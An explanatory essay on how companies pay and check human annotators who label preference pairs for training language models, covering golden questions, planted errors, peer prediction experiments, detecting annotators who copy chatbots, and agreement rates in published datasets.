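To find suitable pairs cheaply, the researchers use a reward model and keep the pairs where its predicted split of preferences is furthest from 50 percent. They suggest that experts then review the selection. For the tenth of pairs the model was most certain about, it agreed with the human label more than 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets they tested.

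The recommended number of golden questions is between a few tens and a hundred, because annotators can attack a system that has too few. A short test also tends to miss annotators who make only a partial effort. Someone who reads 80 percent of pairs and flips a coin on the rest passes the ten-question test about two thirds of the time.

More questions help less than ordinary statistics would suggest. Suppose that the company pays a bonus for passing. If the annotator's level of care were fixed safely above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would fall exponentially with the number of questions $n$. If it were 1 in 10 with 25 questions, it would be about 1 in 10,000 with 100. But annotators choose how careful to be. As the test becomes more precise, they can save effort by moving closer to the pass mark, where luck still matters. Liu and colleagues prove that the variance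 in whether a suitably careful annotator passes then shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

The company's loss from not being able to observe care directly also shrinks at this rate. Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. In work on expert relabelling and repeated pairs, Liu and colleagues show that if the company pays in proportion to the score instead of paying a bonus for passing, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so the same increase in questions reduces it by a factor of 4. No contract can improve on that rate.

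### What easy questions say about hard ones

These calculations assume that annotators are equally likely to read every pair. Annotators may instead skim every pair, which is enough to spot a nonsensical response but not to choose between two decent ones.

The golden-question paper contains a model of this too, although the researchers don't use it to compare easy and hard pairs. It is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in scores multiplied by a level of commitment $\theta$ between 0 and 1:

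$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

On a golden question with a score gap of 6, an annotator with $\theta$ = 0.5 chooses the better response 95.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for a fully committed annotator. The half-committed annotator passes the ten-question test 92 percent of the time. On a close call such as the necklace pair, with a gap of 0.8, this annotator favours the higher-scoring response only 60 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a committed one. About half the useful signal is lost on the hard pairs, but the loss is hardly visible in the golden-question results.

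In *HREF* (2024), a project on evaluating how well models follow instructions, annotators had to label at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly to qualify. On the real pairs, which were harder and took about three minutes each, they agreed with one another 67 percent of the time on average. Careful people often disagree about preferences, so this rate doesn't mean the annotators were careless, but the qualifying test can't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness.

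Golden questions are also weak against copying if a reward model chooses them. If one model is nearly certain about a pair and people agree with it, an annotator's chatbot will probably agree too, so an annotator who copies the chatbot should pass about as often as a careful reader. The principal can do better with golden questions on which the annotator's shortcut gives the wrong answer. It is fairly easy to find questions that catch annotators who just pick the longer response, because many long responses are plainly worse than short ones. To catch annotators who copy a chatbot, the principal needs pairs on which people are nearly unanimous and a good chatbot disagrees with them.

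### Paying people to check a machine that is usually right

Companies sometimes show annotators a model's suggested label and ask them to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies how to pay for this work when a correct label exists and pay depends on accuracy. Let $p$ be the chance that the suggestion is wrong.

Suppose again that careful reading costs 25 cents, and that it catches every error. Reading only changes the result when the suggestion is wrong, so a payment of $R$ for each correct label gives the annotator an average of $pR$ for reading. The payment must be at least 25 cents divided by $p$, which is $2.50 if the model makes errors on 10 percent of pairs and $25 if it makes errors on 1 percent. The annotator collects this payment on nearly every pair, because nearly every suggestion is right. Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear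 payment rule, if annotators are neutral about risk, the expected payment must be at least

$$\frac{C}{p}$$

where $C$ depends on how much effort the principal wants. They call this incentive collapse. It is the spot-check formula again, with a gap between careful and cheap reports that shrinks as the model improves.

More elaborate rules, such as bonuses for overall accuracy, have a lower bound that also grows without limit:

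$$\mu^{-1}\!\left(C\log\frac1p\right)$$

The function $\mu$ describes how much the annotator values money. If every dollar is worth the same to them, each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount to the minimum payment. The proof puts a lower bound on what a small gain in accuracy must be worth to the annotator. When accuracy is $x$, a fraction $1-x$ of the labels is wrong and more effort can correct only those, so the gain must be worth at least $C/(1-x)$ per unit of accuracy. Adding up these amounts as accuracy rises gives the logarithm.

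This proof requires one payment rule to work at every error rate. A principal that knows the error rate can pay less. If the model errs on 1 percent of pairs, the principal could pay $40 for a batch of 100 labels only if all of them are correct. An annotator who copies every suggestion earns the $40 37 percent of the time, so reading all 100 pairs raises their expected pay by about $25.40, slightly more than the $25 it costs them. The principal then pays 40 cents a label instead of $25. But the principal must know the correct answer to all 100 pairs, and careful annotators must almost never make mistakes, and neither is true of preference labels.

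Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had already described the linear case as the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that a company might rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people paying attention. The article also suggests using AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know which outputs to check.

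With preference labels, bonuses can stop working long before the chatbot is nearly perfect. Suppose the principal checks every pair in the mixed crowd against a careful evaluator. The bonus needed to make reading worthwhile is $2 per match if the chatbot's choices are unrelated to the considered preference. It rises to $3.25 if they match that preference on 60 percent of pairs, $8.60 at 70 percent and $50 at 75 percent, just short of the point where no bonus is enough.

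### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to make the assistant wrong more often, but only where the principal knows the answer. On a random share $\rho$ of tasks, the principal shows the annotator a deliberately wrong suggestion and pays a bonus $b$ if they correct it. The annotator then chooses a level of effort $e$ that satisfies

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e)=c'(e)$$

where $q'(e)$ is the increase in the chance of catching an error from a little more effort, and $c'(e)$ is the cost of that effort. The model's own error rate no longer appears. If 5 percent of suggestions are planted errors and catching one earns $5, reading is worth 25 cents a pair on average, however good the model becomes.

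The principal can plant errors by altering correct suggestions or by reusing real mistakes that annotators have corrected. Altered suggestions are easier to produce in bulk, but annotators may learn to recognise them. Real mistakes look natural but are limited in number. The scheme still works if annotators only suspect which tasks are planted, because their effort depends on how likely they think the current task is to carry a bonus. It fails if they can identify the planted errors with certainty before doing any work.

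In simulations with data from a political survey, the method reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent compared with three alternatives. It also beat the alternatives when the simulated annotators underestimated by 20 percent the chance that an ordinary task was planted, and when they put in only a quarter to three quarters of the effort that the principal expected. But all the experiments used simulated annotators and data with known outcomes.

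Planted errors need a known right answer, so they only work on easy pairs, which are a small part of preference labelling. A company can suggest that a rude, factually wrong response is better than a helpful one and expect careful annotators to object. It can't do this with the necklace pair, where an annotator who accepts the suggestion may simply agree with it. Past corrections don't supply right answers either, because an annotator who overruled a model's preference may only have had a different taste. Like golden questions, planted errors are therefore little help in checking whether annotators read the close pairs.

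The principal must also control the assistant. If annotators paste pairs into their own chatbot, it will usually reject an obviously wrong suggestion, so they can collect the bonus without reading the pairs. Yin and colleagues suggest that a principal that doesn't control the assistant could select tasks the assistant gets wrong, though this may make the tasks less representative. For preferences, these would have to be pairs where people clearly agree on the better response and popular chatbots pick the other one. As chatbots improve, such pairs become harder to find, and the company has to rely more on other methods, such as having reviewers look for signs of AI use.

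### Grading users by whether they prefer the stronger model

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their own users, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. The company can't easily use golden questions or repeats here, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating one answer with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one, then tracking how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer.

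If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $m$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac12+\eta\left(m-\frac12\right)$$

When $m$ is 0.74, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 74 percent of the time, while a user with an attentiveness of 0.2, who mostly clicks at random, chooses it 55 percent of the time. The company uses expectation-maximization to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then drops the labels of those who seem least attentive. It doesn't need to know which answer is better on any particular prompt to do this.

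But it does require a value for $m$. A fully attentive user with an $m$ of 0.6 behaves like a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 and an $m$ of 1, since both choose the stronger model 60 percent of the time. Cai and Li suggest estimating $m$ from a few tens of pairs labelled by engineers or language experts, which still requires trusted reports, but fewer of them. With 50 such labels, an estimate of 0.74 could easily be off by 0.12 in either direction. A user who picks the stronger model 62 percent of the time could then have an attentiveness anywhere between 0.33 and 1.

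They also assume that $m$ is the same for everyone. Someone who asks only simple questions may honestly see little difference between the models, and someone who likes short answers may prefer the weaker one. The company would discard both users' labels as careless. Cai and Li suggest that grouping users or accounting for their prompts could help.

In their main tests, Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each. They trained a model on the labels of the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. Its win rate against the original model was usually several points higher than that of a model trained on everyone's labels, for example 67 percent instead of 63. When the two answers came from the same model, filtering did not change the win rate, as expected, because even attentive users then have no reason to favour one side.

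The simulated attentive users chose whichever answer a reward model scored higher, and the inattentive ones chose at random. A real person who always submitted that reward model's choice would therefore count as perfectly attentive. Unpaid users have little reason to do this, so random clicking may be the bigger problem on a chatbot website. Paid annotators have a reason, and if a company graded them this way, those who asked a chatbot which answer was better could look more attentive than those who read the answers themselves.

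## Experiments with paid participants and simulated cheaters

The theory of payments and audits assumes that annotators recognize the strategy that pays best and follow it. Real people may overlook that strategy, or tell the truth even when lying would pay. The experiments that test this assumption most directly used sweets, coloured balls and health questions, and their results were mixed. For preference data, the evidence comes from a small trial with paid annotators and a larger simulation.

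### Twenty rounds of trick or treat

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction with a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. Each child secretly gets either M&M's or a gummy bear, and the chance of M&M's is 20 percent at one type of house and 70 percent at the other. A clown then asks all the children what they got and pays them according to how their claims compare. A child who gets a gummy bear has some evidence about the type of house, and should now think any other child has a 66 percent chance of having one, up from 55 percent.

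Nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played the game after passing a quiz on the rules. Under the peer prediction rules, they played in groups of three or four and kept the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier claims. Everyone earned $1 plus their average payment per round, which could range from 10 cents to $1.50.

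The researchers tried four payment rules. Under all of them, honesty is an equilibrium.

| Payment rule | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all make the same claim | Where the games ended up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one peer pays, M&M's most | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | All "M&M's" in 46% of games, all honest in about 5% |
| Matching one peer pays, both sweets equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | All "gummy bears" in 36%, all honest in under 4% |
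| Dissenting from a unanimous group pays slightly more than joining it | $0.90 | $0.80 | Apparently random claims in 11%, all honest in none |
| Unanimity pays almost nothing | $0.50 | $0.15 | All "M&M's" in under 2%, all honest in none |

The second rule gave players no financial reason to choose one sweet over the other. But players explained afterwards that they had settled on gummy bears because they were slightly more common. Length is a much more obvious cue for annotators to settle on when they compare a long response with a short one.

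The last two rules stopped players from making unanimous claims but didn't make them honest. Under the last rule, the incentive to be honest was also weak. If everyone else is honest, a player with a gummy bear expects 39 cents for admitting it and 37 cents for claiming M&M's, a difference few people would notice.

A further 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round, and two thirds of them told the truth in every round. Under three of the peer prediction rules, only 15 to 20 percent did. Gao, Mao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic behaviour.

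That condition matters because honesty required no effort in this game. Players saw their sweet before they answered, so a flat payment couldn't make them lazy, whereas a preference annotator has to read two responses to know which one they prefer. The flat-pay players also never saw anyone else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of having partners. The instructions also stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check, and a company wouldn't present a labelling job that way.

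The payment rules were also older and simpler than the correlated agreement score, which gives no reward for always making the same claim. The experiment is good evidence that people find and use a profitable strategy for coordinating, but it doesn't show how they would behave under a rule that made that strategy unprofitable.

### Where payment by peers helped

In their later paper on spot checks, Gao and colleagues describe the experimental record as mixed and list several studies in which people reported truthfully. In one, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2012) asked psychologists in an anonymous survey whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. The group with the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group. People have a reason to hide such behaviour, so more admissions probably mean more honest answers.

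However, the psychologists never saw the scoring formula. The researchers told them only that the method came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded telling the truth. The result therefore shows that people respond to a credible promise that honesty will be rewarded, not that they respond to the formula itself. That promise may be enough for a one-time survey, but someone who labels pairs for weeks has time to find out whether it is true.

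A study by Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) is harder to interpret. It used a description of the truth serum as one of several incentives for online raters. Gao and colleagues count it among the successes, but the trick-or-treat paper says the study adopted a peer prediction scheme without evaluating the scheme.

The clearest positive evidence comes from *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information* (Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, 2025), which gave participants a rule simple enough to explain in full. Each answer to a yes-or-no question is a bet. "Yes" pays the percentage of people who say yes minus the percentage the organisers expected beforehand, and "no" pays the opposite. Someone whose own experience is "yes" should think "yes" is more common than expected, so they should expect to profit from saying so.

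In the first experiment, 210 American students looked at ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. The researchers had chosen one box in each pair at random as the "actual box", and participants had to pick one. They could draw a ball from the actual box first, but only after counting the zeros in a grid of digits. The task is a fair stand-in for reading a pair of responses, because in both cases getting useful information takes tedious work.

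Compared with a flat fee, peer betting raised the share of tasks on which people did the counting by 14 to 16 percentage points. Paying people for picking the right box, which requires an answer key, raised it by 23 points, so peer betting achieved nearly two thirds of that effect. Participants who drew a ball usually picked the box it pointed to.

Participants who skipped the counting could have exploited the rule, but they didn't. In one pair, the organisers expected 60 percent of picks to go to the left box. If that box held 80 yellow and 20 blue balls, and everyone counted and answered honestly, participants would average 8 pence on the pair. If 95 percent of people had clicked "left" without counting, they would have earned 35 pence each. Instead, participants who skipped the counting picked the left box about as often as the organisers expected.

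### Admissions without an answer key

The second experiment used questions whose answers nobody could check. In autumn 2020, 642 students in the UK marked eight statements true or false. The statements described situations that went against Covid-19 guidance, such as sharing a lift in the past week. Some students received a flat fee, and others received a smaller fee plus bets against the previous week's answers. A third group received the flat fee but also saw the previous week's figures, to test whether the figures alone changed people's answers.

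Peer betting raised the rate of admissions by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 or 9 in the second, compared with the flat fee. Showing the figures alone had no clear effect. But when the statements said "at least twice" instead of "at least once", the bets made no difference. Baillon and colleagues suggest that people find repeated breaches harder to excuse, and so are more reluctant to admit them. Response times, their rough measure of mental effort, were longer under peer betting in the first week but not clearly longer in the second.

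The increase in admissions may not reflect greater honesty. The first week's bets used figures from an earlier flat-fee survey, so a participant who guessed that the bets would lead others to admit more had a financial reason to answer "true" regardless of what they had done. The second week's bets used the first week's peer betting results, which should have removed most of this advantage, and the increase was nearly as large. This makes it more likely that participants were answering more honestly, but there is no record of who shared a lift to confirm it.

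People could easily win a similar bet on preference labels without reading the responses. Suppose the company shuffles the responses, so the expected share for each position is 50 percent. Careful people who split 60 to 40 on a pair would earn an average of 2 pence. If everyone instead chose by length and misjudged it one time in ten, they would average 32 pence.

### What separates the cases

The size of the stakes doesn't explain the difference very well. In the trick-or-treat game, if everyone claimed M&M's instead of answering honestly, it was worth 59 cents on top of a base payment of $1. In the ball experiment, clicking "left" together would have been worth an extra 27 pence on a single pair, and there were ten pairs. Participants in the ball experiment had an incentive that was at least comparable, but they didn't act on it.

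Understanding the rule does not by itself explain why people cheat, either. The trick-or-treat players had passed a quiz, but participants in the ball experiment also understood their rule well, and only four of the 210 failed a question about it at the end. The psychologists are the exception, because nobody explained the formula to them.

Repetition with feedback is a more convincing explanation. Under the first trick-or-treat rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8 percent to 46 percent as players saw what their partners were doing. In the ball experiment and the surveys, each person answered alone and couldn't adjust to the others. But feedback doesn't explain everything, because a third of the trick-or-treat players under that rule claimed M&M's in every round. Some people see the profitable strategy immediately, and the rest of the group needs time to join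 them.

The experiments also differ in what the payment had to achieve. When honest reporting took no effort, most people were honest for a flat payment, and peer prediction gave them a reason to look for a strategy that paid more than honesty. When participants had to work to get the information, those on a flat payment left some of that work undone, and paying them based on their peers' reports could improve on that.

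Reading responses takes effort, so an incentive could improve preference annotation. But annotators do the work for long periods and can discuss it with each other. Gao, Mao and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers constantly discussed tasks on outside forums, and the researchers monitored those forums to stop details of the experiment from spreading. A reasonable guess is that peer prediction would make annotators more careful at first, then less careful as they learned other ways to earn the payments.

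None of these experiments gave participants a signal that varied from item to item and took little effort to use, so the lazy strategies were to give a fixed answer or guess. A company worries about annotators who choose the longer response or ask a chatbot. These experiments provide little evidence about how quickly paid people would discover that such answers earn more under a correlated agreement score.

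### Ninety annotators and two kinds of golden question

Liu and colleagues ran their golden-question trial on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. Each of 90 annotators compared nine pairs of responses and chose the safer one. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and annotators earned a bonus worth half their base payment if they answered both correctly. The task description warned them that the test would look similar to the other questions.

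For half of the annotators, the golden questions were two ordinary pairs in which a reward model gave one response a more than 99.99 percent probability of being preferred. The other half saw the same pairs with an added sentence identifying the item as an attention check and stating which response to select. The researchers measured how often annotators matched the dataset's existing labels on the other seven pairs.

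| Golden questions | Accuracy of annotators who passed | Accuracy of annotators who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pairs with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap suggests that ordinary-looking questions better separate careful annotators from careless ones, as the theory of golden questions predicts. But the two gaps differ by only 4 points. With seven questions per person, the standard error of that difference from chance alone is about 5 points, even in the most favourable case, where half of each group failed. The result is consistent with the theory, but the trial is far too small to confirm it.

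The instructed version also had a design problem, because an added sentence in one question conflicted with the general instructions to choose the safer response. The question was about how to use social media to make a former partner feel bad, and annotators were supposed to select the response that explained how. An annotator who read both responses carefully and followed the general instructions would have failed the check. This could make instructed questions look worse at identifying careful people than they would be if they were better written.

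A more basic limitation is that the trial didn't involve taste. The researchers chose all nine pairs because a reward model was confident about them, and they asked participants to judge safety, on which most people agree. The trial also had no group without golden questions, so it can't show whether such questions make people more careful or only identify those who already are.

### Do people's labels share more than a chatbot's?

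Zhang and colleagues tested their conditioned score on existing labels, without recruiting anyone. Their preference data has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts on a five-point scale from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". They also used 3,459 social media comments, each rated by five Mechanical Turk workers as hateful, offensive or toxic. Five language models labelled the same items: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and small models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

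Before simulating cheating, the researchers tested four hypotheses based on the conditions behind their two guarantees. Both hypotheses behind the stronger guarantee failed because, even after conditioning, a copier's answers were generally still related to careful people's labels and to other copiers' answers.

The weaker guarantee did better. As long as the principal sampled the copier's model, two people's labels shared more information than a person's labels and a copier's answers did on every dataset. Two people's labels also shared more than two copiers' answers did, except on the preference data when the copiers and the principal all used GPT-4. The margin was narrow for GPT-3.5 on the toxicity ratings, where two people's labels shared 0.167 and two copiers' answers shared 0.161.

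Before any conditioning, however, GPT-4's preference labels shared more information with a human's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. The experts' labels shared more information only after the researchers conditioned on a second, independent set of GPT-4 answers.

Under ordinary peer prediction, an annotator whose peers were careful experts would therefore have earned more by submitting GPT-4's answers than by answering as a careful expert.

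### Catching simulated cheaters

Nobody knows which of the original annotators cheated, so Zhang and colleagues replaced a random share of them with three kinds of simulated cheaters. Some submitted a language model's answer on every item, some drew answers at random in the same proportions as the real labels, and some gave the dataset's most common label 90 percent of the time and guessed the rest of the time. Each kind made up between 0 and 20 percent of the crowd. The researchers then scored everyone with several methods and checked whether the cheaters received the lowest scores.

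The measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen real annotator scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A method that can't tell them apart has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. A method with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rank cheaters above real annotators.

The table gives the average AUC on the preference data, with the 10th percentile across the simulated crowds in brackets.

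| Model that the cheaters copied | Correlated agreement | Expectation-maximization | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.68 (0.41) | 0.85 (0.77) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.86 (0.69) | 0.96 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| Mistral | 0.89 (0.75) | 0.94 (0.87) | 0.93 (0.88) |
| Gemma | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.92 (0.85) | 0.92 (0.86) |
| Phi | 0.82 (0.63) | 0.97 (0.94) | 0.93 (0.88) |

Conditioning made a large difference when the cheaters used GPT-4. The two older methods did poorly on average. In the worst crowds, they ranked cheaters above real annotators more often than not, so a company that dismissed its lowest scorers would have tended to keep the cheaters.

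When the cheaters copied a weaker model, expectation-maximization did as well as the conditioned score or better, even though it uses no information about the model. A weak model's labels differ enough from people's that cheaters who copy them are easy to identify as unreliable. The older methods fail when the model is good enough that its labels resemble people's, so the GPT-4 row is the most relevant one today.

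An alternative is to count agreement between two annotators only when their answer differs from the chatbot's. This averaged 0.70 with GPT-4 cheaters and 0.45 in the worst crowds, so discounting every answer the chatbot would give is not enough.

Conditioning mattered less on the toxicity data when the cheaters used GPT-4. For toxic comments, the conditioned score was 0.91, versus 0.89 for correlated agreement and 0.85 for expectation-maximization. The gains over correlated agreement were larger with the three small models, about 0.1.

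An AUC of 0.85 still leaves many mistakes. Suppose a company has 80 careful annotators and 20 cheaters, and is willing to dismiss 8 of the careful ones by mistake. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the company would catch about 11 of the 20 cheaters. With an AUC of 0.70, it would catch about 6. The conditioned score could help a company decide whose work to inspect, but refusing to pay someone because of it would be harsh.

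The company doesn't need the chatbot's answers for every item. With language model copiers fixed at 15 percent of the crowd, sampling answers for half of the items was enough to beat correlated agreement in every case but one, and sometimes a fifth was enough. The researchers also simulated copiers who chose at random between two models. They computed two scores for each annotator, one conditioned on each model, and used the lower one. This method was again the most reliable, although the company knew which two models to try.

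### Applying the idea to written reviews

Zhang and colleagues also tried a version for text, using human reviews of 500 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. GPT-4 turned each review into a list of 19 numbers, one for each topic such as novelty or clarity: 1 for praise, −1 for criticism and 0 for no comment. If $x$ is one reviewer's list and $u$ is the list for a review that the principal generated, scaled to length 1, then

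$$x' = x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

removes the part of $x$ that points in the same direction as the generated review. The principal compares what is left of two reviewers' lists. This separated real reviewers from simulated cheaters better than comparing the full lists, though the researchers see a lot of room for improvement and the theoretical guarantees don't cover it.

### What the simulation leaves out

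The simulation treats every original label as honest and careful. The researchers acknowledge that some of the original annotators may have cheated, and that others may have had unusually difficult items. If some had copied a chatbot, a good method would give them low scores, which would be treated as errors when calculating the AUC and make the conditioned score look worse than it is. Copying would also increase the measured agreement between people and GPT-4, so it may partly explain the finding that GPT-4 predicted people's labels better than a fellow expert did.

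The simulated cheaters are also very simple. None of them chooses by length, or reads the easy pairs and asks a chatbot about the close ones. They don't respond to the score, whereas many of the trick-or-treat players changed strategy within 20 rounds once they saw what paid. A method that finds cheaters who don't know about it may find fewer once their pay depends on its score.

The principal has an unrealistic advantage too. In the main tests, it uses the same model as the cheaters and the same prompt, which tells the model to ignore length and consider helpfulness and truthfulness. A real principal would not know which model or prompt the cheaters used.

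Copiers of a language model make up at most a fifth of the simulated crowd, so most of a copier's peers are not copying the same model. This favors the conditioned score because, after conditioning, a GPT-4 copier's answers have less in common with a person's than two people's answers have with each other. Two GPT-4 copiers, however, still have more in common than two people do. The AUC of 0.85 therefore doesn't apply to a crowd made up mostly of GPT-4 copiers, who would often be scored against one another.

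Newer models have long superseded all five that the researchers tested. If a current model matches people's preferences more closely than GPT-4 did, the older methods should do even worse against cheaters who copy its answers. How well conditioning would work also depends on how consistently the model answers. Measuring this by running a current model three times on all 10,461 comparisons would cost about $300, at less than a cent per label.

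## What annotation in use shows

Researchers decided who cheated in the simulations, but a company that buys labels from thousands of people doesn't know who is cheating. It can measure how often its annotators agree with one another and watch how they work. Published datasets and reports from annotation workplaces show how much each method helps.

### How often people agree

When researchers first trained language models on preference labels, annotators agreed with each other a little under three quarters of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports 72 percent agreement on comparisons of summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), on OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports 73 percent among the contractors who produced the training labels. A second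 group of contractors agreed 77 percent of the time, although OpenAI had hired them without the screening test the first group had passed.

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure, about 63 percent, but this is agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. It comes from about 320 comparisons that the researchers suspect were unrepresentative. Anthropic chose its main workers by how well they wrote in conversation with the model and didn't filter them by label quality.

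How often people agree depends heavily on which pairs they see and what they have to judge. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons and 80 percent of the easiest. Where they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95 percent. Discussion can raise agreement by helping people notice errors they had missed or by leading them to defer to a colleague, and the rate doesn't show which happened. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 62 percent agreement when crowdworkers gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement was 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was therefore probably about how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

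Agreement hasn't obviously improved since. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options for each item, and all three agreed on 39 percent of items, compared with the 6 percent expected by chance. Any two of them therefore agreed about 57 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The lawyers Yang and colleagues recruited agreed with the majority of their fellow lawyers 66 percent of the time about which level of quality was better.

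One reason may be that the paired responses are getting closer in quality. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* kept only the two best reports on each question for experts to compare. Anthropic saw the same trend within a single project, where a model trained to predict its workers' choices was right on 74 percent of pairs from the earliest system but only 67 percent from the latest and best one.

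None of this shows whether the annotators read the responses. InstructGPT's 73 percent agreement rate is consistent with annotators who each match a shared preference 84 percent of the time. It is equally consistent with annotators who all agree on 45 percent of pairs, perhaps the obvious ones, and choose at random on the rest.

### Agreement after removing the disagreement

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets, partly because their makers removed the labels that disagreed. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an Nvidia dataset, measures agreement between ratings with weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, including collecting up to five ratings for each response and keeping the three that agreed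 most.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for a successor dataset with 40,476 comparisons. Three to five annotators compared each pair of responses on a six-point scale. The researchers again kept the three most similar labels, and they dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

With only two options, this kind of selection would make the figure meaningless, because at least three of any five annotators would always agree. Keeping the three most similar labels would produce perfect agreement even if all five had chosen at random. A six-point scale leaves more room for disagreement, so selection inflates the figure less, but still inflates it. Wang and colleagues also credit strict recruitment and quality control, which may well have helped. But their figure measures agreement among the labels they kept, not how often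 two of their annotators would agree on a new pair.

The filter also removes pairs on which careful people have different tastes. Wang and colleagues suggest that large disagreements may arise because a pair is too subjective or because annotators missed something important, but the filter doesn't distinguish between these causes.

The strength of a recorded preference may partly reflect how a vendor trained its annotators. In Wang and colleagues' data, one vendor, Scale AI, supplied annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and another, Translated, supplied them for questions in other languages. The final preferences from Scale AI cluster around a clear verdict for one response or the other, while those from Translated cluster around no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, though the multilingual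 questions may also have been easier, with less difference between the responses.

Averages are more stable than individual labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and estimated overall preferences from each half. The split-half reliability was about 0.97. A company that wants to know which of two advertising formats people prefer on average can therefore get a reproducible answer from annotators who often disagree. But the two halves would agree just as well if most annotators used the same shortcut.

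A better record of how opinion divides needs many labels per item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. Even ten labels give only a rough estimate. If 60 percent of people prefer one response, the share in a sample of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points. With the usual three to five labels, a buyer can hardly tell whether people disagree or whether they agree and one annotator was careless.

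### People with no preference to report

An annotator may read both responses and still have no real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to argue that this is a serious problem for RLHF. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave barely related answers. Many had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

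Ghafouri and colleagues looked for something similar in two datasets. PRISM includes people's scores for chatbot responses, and PluriHarms includes people's ratings of how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a difference of at least 15 points as an inconsistency because one person's scores typically varied by roughly that much.

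By this measure, 20 percent of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM were inconsistent, and 36 percent of 673 in PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem. Its 673 pairs of ratings come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers judged one prompt to be more harmful, so people had good reason to rate them differently. For the three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 29 percent of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One annotator gave the maximum score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

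The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored an identical response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases into four types.

| Type of response | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real view but has to give a score | 25 | A stock reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 |
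| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The score reflects confusion or misreading | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real view, which may not be fully settled | 1 | A response agreeing with a political opinion got 63 and 85 |

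These counts don't show how common each type is among all labels. The researchers selected cases in which people contradicted themselves, so settled preferences were bound to be rare. They also used the content to decide between types. For example, a changing score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because nobody could be expected to hold a firm view of it. The finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is therefore not very informative.

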